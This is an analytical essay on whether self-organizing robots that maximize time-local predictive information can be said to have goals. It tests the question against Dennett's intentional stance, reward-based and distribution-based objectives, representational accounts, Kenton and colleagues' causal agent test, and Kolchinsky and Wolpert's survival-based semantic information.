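The thermostat comparison works less well when the predictions have to be specific. The single-neuron wheel keeps turning forward and backward, even though its average TiPI would be higher at rest. An agent that wanted high TiPI and knew this would stay at rest.

Dennett allows for imperfect rationality. One starts by assuming a perfectly rational agent and lowers the estimate as the evidence requires. We could therefore treat the wheel as an agent that considers only the present moment and ignores how a change in its connections will affect later readings. This predicts the oscillation, but working out what such an agent would do requires calculating the slope of TiPI at the current reading, which is the same calculation the rule performs. We are then making a design-stance prediction, even if we phrase it in terms of what the wheel wants.

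For robots with many joints, knowing the goal gives an observer very little help in predicting behavior. A chess player can look for a good move without knowing the opponent's program, because the rules of chess determine what each move does. To find the movement of an 18-joint ring with the highest PI, an observer would have to simulate the ring on the ground under a huge number of possible controllers. Running the robot's actual rule in the simulator is much easier. Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful when a system is well designed for its goal and the other stances are impractical. The PI robots don't clearly meet either condition, at least for someone who has the equations.

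The robot also lacks much of what people usually associate with having a goal. It doesn't represent an outcome it is trying to bring about, and it never compares possible plans. The rule it runs only approximates the slope of TiPI and may never reach a maximum.

It isn't enough that the rule changes behavior so as to raise some quantity, because a ball rolling downhill also changes its position so as to lower its height. The wheel itself provides an awkward example. Martius and colleagues show that without noise and with fixed connections, the input $z$ to its neuron always moves down the slope of

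$$U(z) = -c\ln\cosh z - hz + \tfrac12 z^2,$$

where $c$ is the feedback strength and $h$ the offset. This is the landscape with two valleys described earlier. If raising or lowering a quantity were enough for a goal, the wheel would have two, to reach the bottom of a valley and to raise TiPI. They would also conflict, since raising TiPI makes the occupied valley shallower until it disappears. It seems more natural to say that neither is a goal, or that something else has to distinguish them.

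### Why predictive information is not an expected reward

In most of economics and reinforcement learning, having a goal means maximizing the expected value of a fixed score. Predictive information doesn't have this form, and a short proof shows why.

An ordinary reward gives each transition a fixed score. A behavior's expected reward, $J(p)$, is the average of these scores, weighted by the transition probabilities $p$.

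Now suppose that a fair coin decides between two behaviors, $p_0$ and $p_1$. The probability of each transition is then the average of its probabilities under the two behaviors, so

$$J\!\left(\tfrac12 p_0 + \tfrac12 p_1\right) = \tfrac12 J(p_0) + \tfrac12 J(p_1).$$

A mixture always earns the average of what its parts earn.

A stream of only 0s has zero predictive information (PI), and so does a stream of only 1s, because nothing in either is ever uncertain. Suppose a fair coin toss at the start picks one of the two streams. The next reading is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 for someone who hasn't seen the current reading, and certain for someone who has, so the mixture has a PI of 1 bit. If PI were the expected value of a fixed reward, the mixture's PI would be the average of the two streams' PIs, which is zero, so no such reward exists.

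The proof also holds for TiPI, which depends on the first reading in the window, as long as the coin toss happens just after that reading.

A set of wheels with strong feedback behaves much like this mixture. If noise starts a hundred wheels from rest, about half will lock into forward motion and half into backward motion. Across the whole set, a wheel's current direction determines its next one, so the PI is about 1 bit. The PI calculated from a single wheel's direction over time is zero, because that direction never changes.

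If an agent with an ordinary reward values two outcomes equally, it has no reason to give anything up for a coin toss between them. An agent that maximized PI across all the ways its life could go would give something up for a toss between the two streams, even though it would dislike both results equally.

### Scores for whole histories

One might hope to save the ordinary view by letting the score depend on everything that happens to the robot. Let $u(x)$ be any fixed score for a complete history $x$, including all the readings and actions. Its expected value is

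$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \sum_x P(x)\,u(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of that history. The coin toss gives each of the two constant streams a probability of one half, so the expected score is again the average of their separate scores. If these are both zero, the mixture also scores zero instead of 1 bit. It makes no difference how complicated $u$ is, whether it depends on memory, or whether later events count for less.

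The proof concerns PI as a property of probabilities. A program can also calculate PI from a single recording by counting transitions, and the result is a fixed score for that recording. Zahedi and colleagues did this at the end of each episode and added the result to the task reward. In the coin-toss example, each recording would contain only 0s or only 1s, so the calculated PI would always be zero, and so would its expected value.

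Even this recorded PI can't be the average of fixed rewards for single transitions. A constant recording of any length has zero PI, so the rewards for the transitions from 0 to 0 and from 1 to 1 must both be zero. But a recording of a thousand 0s followed by a thousand 1s has a PI of about 0.99 bits. For the average over its 1,999 transitions to equal that, the reward for the single change from 0 to 1 would have to be almost 2,000 bits. With two thousand of each symbol, it would have to be about twice as large.

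### Goals about distributions

The proof shows that PI is not an ordinary reward, but some sensible goals aren't ordinary rewards either. For example, a lottery operator may want every ticket to have the same chance. This goal concerns the probabilities, so no single draw can satisfy or violate it.

Reinforcement learning also includes objectives of this kind. State-entropy maximization, for example, scores how evenly an agent spreads its visits over its possible states. Many of these objectives are concave functions of the behavior's probabilities, so a mixture of behaviors scores at least as high as the average of its parts. Under a convex function, a mixture scores at most as high as that average. One-step PI is neither concave nor convex, as the table shows. In each row, a fair coin picks one of two behaviors at the start, and the values are in bits.

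| Behaviors in the mixture | PI of each | PI of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Only 0s; only 1s | 0; 0 | 1 |
| Always repeat the last value; always switch (both from a random first value) | 1; 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the current value is equally likely to be followed by a 0 or a 1, because the coin may have picked either behavior. Mixing can therefore create PI or destroy it. This makes PI awkward to maximize, since a learner can't rely on the guarantees that concavity provides. PI still ranks behaviors from better to worse, which is all a goal has to do on the broader view of goals.

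A drawback of the broader view is that it gives every system a goal, even a rock. For any system, we can define a score that is highest when the probabilities of its behavior are exactly what they already are.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Ordinary rewards have a similar problem. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the reward that observed behavior maximizes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that this reward is never unique, because any policy is optimal if every action earns the same reward. Any deterministic policy is also optimal under a less obviously trivial reward that gives 1 point for the action the policy takes and 0 for all others.

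This applies to a TiPI robot even though its connections keep changing. If we count both its current connections and its readings as its state, the same state always leads to the same command. With state defined this way, the robot has a fixed policy. Both rewards fit that policy exactly, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the robot has a goal.

Goals about distributions are even easier to fit to behavior. The earlier wheel controller kept its direction 95% of the time after a slow reading. No fixed reward makes this the single best policy. If keeping direction earned more in the long run than reversing, the controller should never reverse, and if the two earned the same, any other percentage would be just as good. But a goal of keeping direction in exactly 95% of these cases singles out this policy.

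Dennett's account partly rules out such fits. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that, on his view, assuming an object is rational has to be useful for predicting what it does. A constant reward doesn't help us predict anything, because it makes every action equally rational. A reward for whatever the robot does yields predictions only if we already know what the robot will do.

PI is in a better position than either of these. Researchers proposed it before they saw what most of these robots would do, and its definition mentions no particular movement. It could have been wrong about them, and in the case of the oscillating wheel it was. On Dennett's account, then, a TiPI robot has a goal of raising PI only to a small degree. The goal predicts some general features of its behavior, such as leaving rest, but it isn't a reliable guide to what the robot will do next. (Maximum entropy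 goal-directedness would let researchers put a number on this, with PI as a utility calculated from recordings.)

### Does the robot represent its goal?

A stricter account requires the system to have some internal representation of what it is trying to achieve. The TiPI robot comes fairly close, because it updates its controller using a running estimate of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which is most of what it would need to calculate its own TiPI.

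But the robot never calculates TiPI. It uses $\Sigma$ only to work out how to change its connections. It has no record of whether TiPI is high or low, and no target value for it. On this account, maximizing TiPI is not a goal of the robot.

By contrast, the planning agent of Biehl and colleagues would count as having PI maximization as a goal, because it represents the expected PI of each plan as a score and uses that score to choose. Two systems can therefore increase the same quantity while only one of them has it as a goal in this sense.

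Dennett would resist the requirement. He warns that people are tempted to think of their beliefs and desires as sentences stored in the head because they can put them into words. He regards the beliefs and desires people put into words as special cases and an unreliable model for the rest. One could say the same of stored scores, but anyone who drops the requirement needs another way to distinguish the wheel from the ball rolling downhill.

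### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers such a way by defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that the method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake the rock for an agent.

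Their basic example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse can choose either direction, but the floor is icy and it slips the other way a quarter of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9 + 0.25\times0.1 = 0.70.$$

Now the experimenter reverses the odds, so the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. Choosing right would succeed only 30% of the time, so the mouse should switch to the left. To test why it switched, the experimenter can stop its choice from affecting where it ends up. Moving the cheese should then no longer affect its choice.

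We can apply this to the single-neuron wheel. Hold the offset at zero, so that the rule settles at a feedback strength of about 1.19, and then halve the effect of the motor. The next reading, apart from noise, becomes

$$s' = \tfrac12\tanh(cs).$$

The rule stops changing $c$ when $2cas = 1$, where $a$ is the neuron's output. At a steady speed the readings are now half as large for the same output, so $c$ has to double to about 2.38. The controller has adapted to a change in what its commands do. If the experimenter disconnects the motor and the forward model learns that commands have no effect, the rule also stops changing $c$.

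Reversing the motor would be a poor test. The wheel would change direction at every step, but $c$ would stay at about 1.19. A system with high TiPI as its goal would have no reason to change $c$ either, because TiPI depends on the square of the loop's sensitivity, and reversing its sign leaves TiPI the same. Kenton and colleagues note that their method needs an intervention that changes which policy is best.

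The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues say that an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it won't adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if the heater had worked that way. They generally don't count a trained policy that no longer learns as an agent, but they do count the process that trained it. So by this test a controller with frozen connections is not an agent, but a controller together with the active TiPI rule is, at least for the wheel with its offset held at zero.

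The test is harder to apply when the offset can change, because Kenton and colleagues measure a policy after learning has converged, and here learning never converges. An experimenter could instead compare averages over many cycles. Kenton and colleagues' proof that the method finds the right agents also assumes that every agent maximizes expected utility. The TiPI rule doesn't maximize expected utility, and neither would a system that maximized PI as a property of probabilities.

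Passing the test doesn't show that PI is the robot's goal. Suppose an experimenter attaches a meter that calculates PI from the robot's readings, then changes the meter to calculate something else. The TiPI rule would continue as before, because the meter has no effect on it. By contrast, the learner in Zahedi and colleagues' 2013 experiments received the calculated PI as part of its reward. Changing that calculation could lead to a different controller, so PI is part of that learner's goal on the causal account. The TiPI robot responds to how its commands affect its readings, but in its case PI is a goal only of the larger system that includes the researchers, who would derive a different rule if they wanted to increase a different quantity.

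### Does it help the robot survive?

All the goals considered so far have come from a designer or an observer. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) look for a goal that belongs to the system itself. They regard self-maintenance as an intrinsic goal of a system that actively maintains its own existence, such as an organism.

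Information that a system has about its surroundings is meaningful, or "semantic", rather than mere correlation if the system needs it to keep existing. One can test this by scrambling the information and observing whether the system lasts as long. If someone moves birds that have hidden food to random forests, the birds can't find their food and more of them die. Rocks moved to different fields last as long as before. Hurricanes also last about as long in new surroundings, if the ocean is still warm and the air above it cool.

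In a simple simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. But it can eat immediately if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them, and only about 1.37 bits are semantic. PI counts every predictive bit equally, whether it predicts a harmless wobble or a fall.

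No published simulation of a TiPI robot lets the robot die, wear out or run out of energy. Scrambling its readings might stop it from rolling, but wouldn't affect whether it continues to exist. On this account, maximizing predictive information is again not a goal, and the same would be true of following almost any other rule on the same robot.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's formula for a system's degree of existence gives an even less favorable result. They define this degree as the negative entropy of the system's states, because an organism can stay alive only in a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its parts. A joint resting in one position has zero entropy and zero PI, while a joint alternating between two positions has 1 bit of each if we don't know where it is in the cycle. The moving joint would therefore "exist" less than the resting one. If scrambling the moving joint's readings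 made it stop, those readings would even count as harmful, like those of a bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

This is more a problem with applying the formula to robots than a discovery about PI. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, and they suggest alternatives such as the probability that the system stays in a state where it can still function. They also acknowledge that the scientist chooses the measure, so even this goal depends partly on an outside observer. They defend their choice by arguing that a system has to keep existing to achieve almost anything else.

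If the robot had a battery, it could run out of power. Exploration might help it find a charger, or might drain the battery first. PI would then matter only to the extent that maximizing it helped or hindered the robot's survival.

### "Goal-free", "self-determined" and "autonomous"

Martius and colleagues can fairly call their robots' exploration "goal-free" as they mostly use the word. They point out that nobody defined a goal for the humanoid from outside. They also associate the goal of a learning process with a final behavior, which their robots never reach. When they ask how goal-free exploration could help a robot "actually pursue goals", they mean later tasks, which a second level of learning could build from the movements the robot has found. But the robot still has an objective function, a term they themselves use for predictive information, so "task-free" would have been clearer.

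The researchers call exploration "self-determined" when it follows only the robot's own internal laws. They similarly define a search as self-directed when a fixed function of the robot's own readings and parameters determines every change to the controller. The TiPI rule meets this definition, but so do many less interesting rules. One example is a rule that reduces prediction error until the robot lies still. Another is a rule that trains the robot to hold one arm up, as long as it calculates its errors from the joint sensors and contains no randomness. A search can meet the definition even if people chose the function, as the researchers did here.

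They also connect this kind of exploration with spontaneity in animals. A deterministic rule can produce variations whose exact source an observer can't identify, and they suggest that a similar process in animals might bring new insights into free will. The robots show that behavior can look spontaneous without any randomness. But this concerns how well an observer can predict the robot, and it leaves open whether the robot has any control over what its rule increases. Unpredictability also fits poorly with the intentional stance, under which a system has goals if attributing them to it helps predict its behavior.

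"Autonomous" is the strongest of the three words. Martius and colleagues reserve autonomy "in the 'genuine' sense" for agents that vary their actions exclusively by their own internal laws, which rules out random choices. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the word for systems that maintain their own existence. A system can fit one definition without fitting the other. Many bacteria keep themselves alive partly by chance, since they find food by swimming in straight runs separated by random turns, which become less frequent when conditions are improving. The Armband can keep rolling without any randomness, but its behavior does nothing to maintain its existence.
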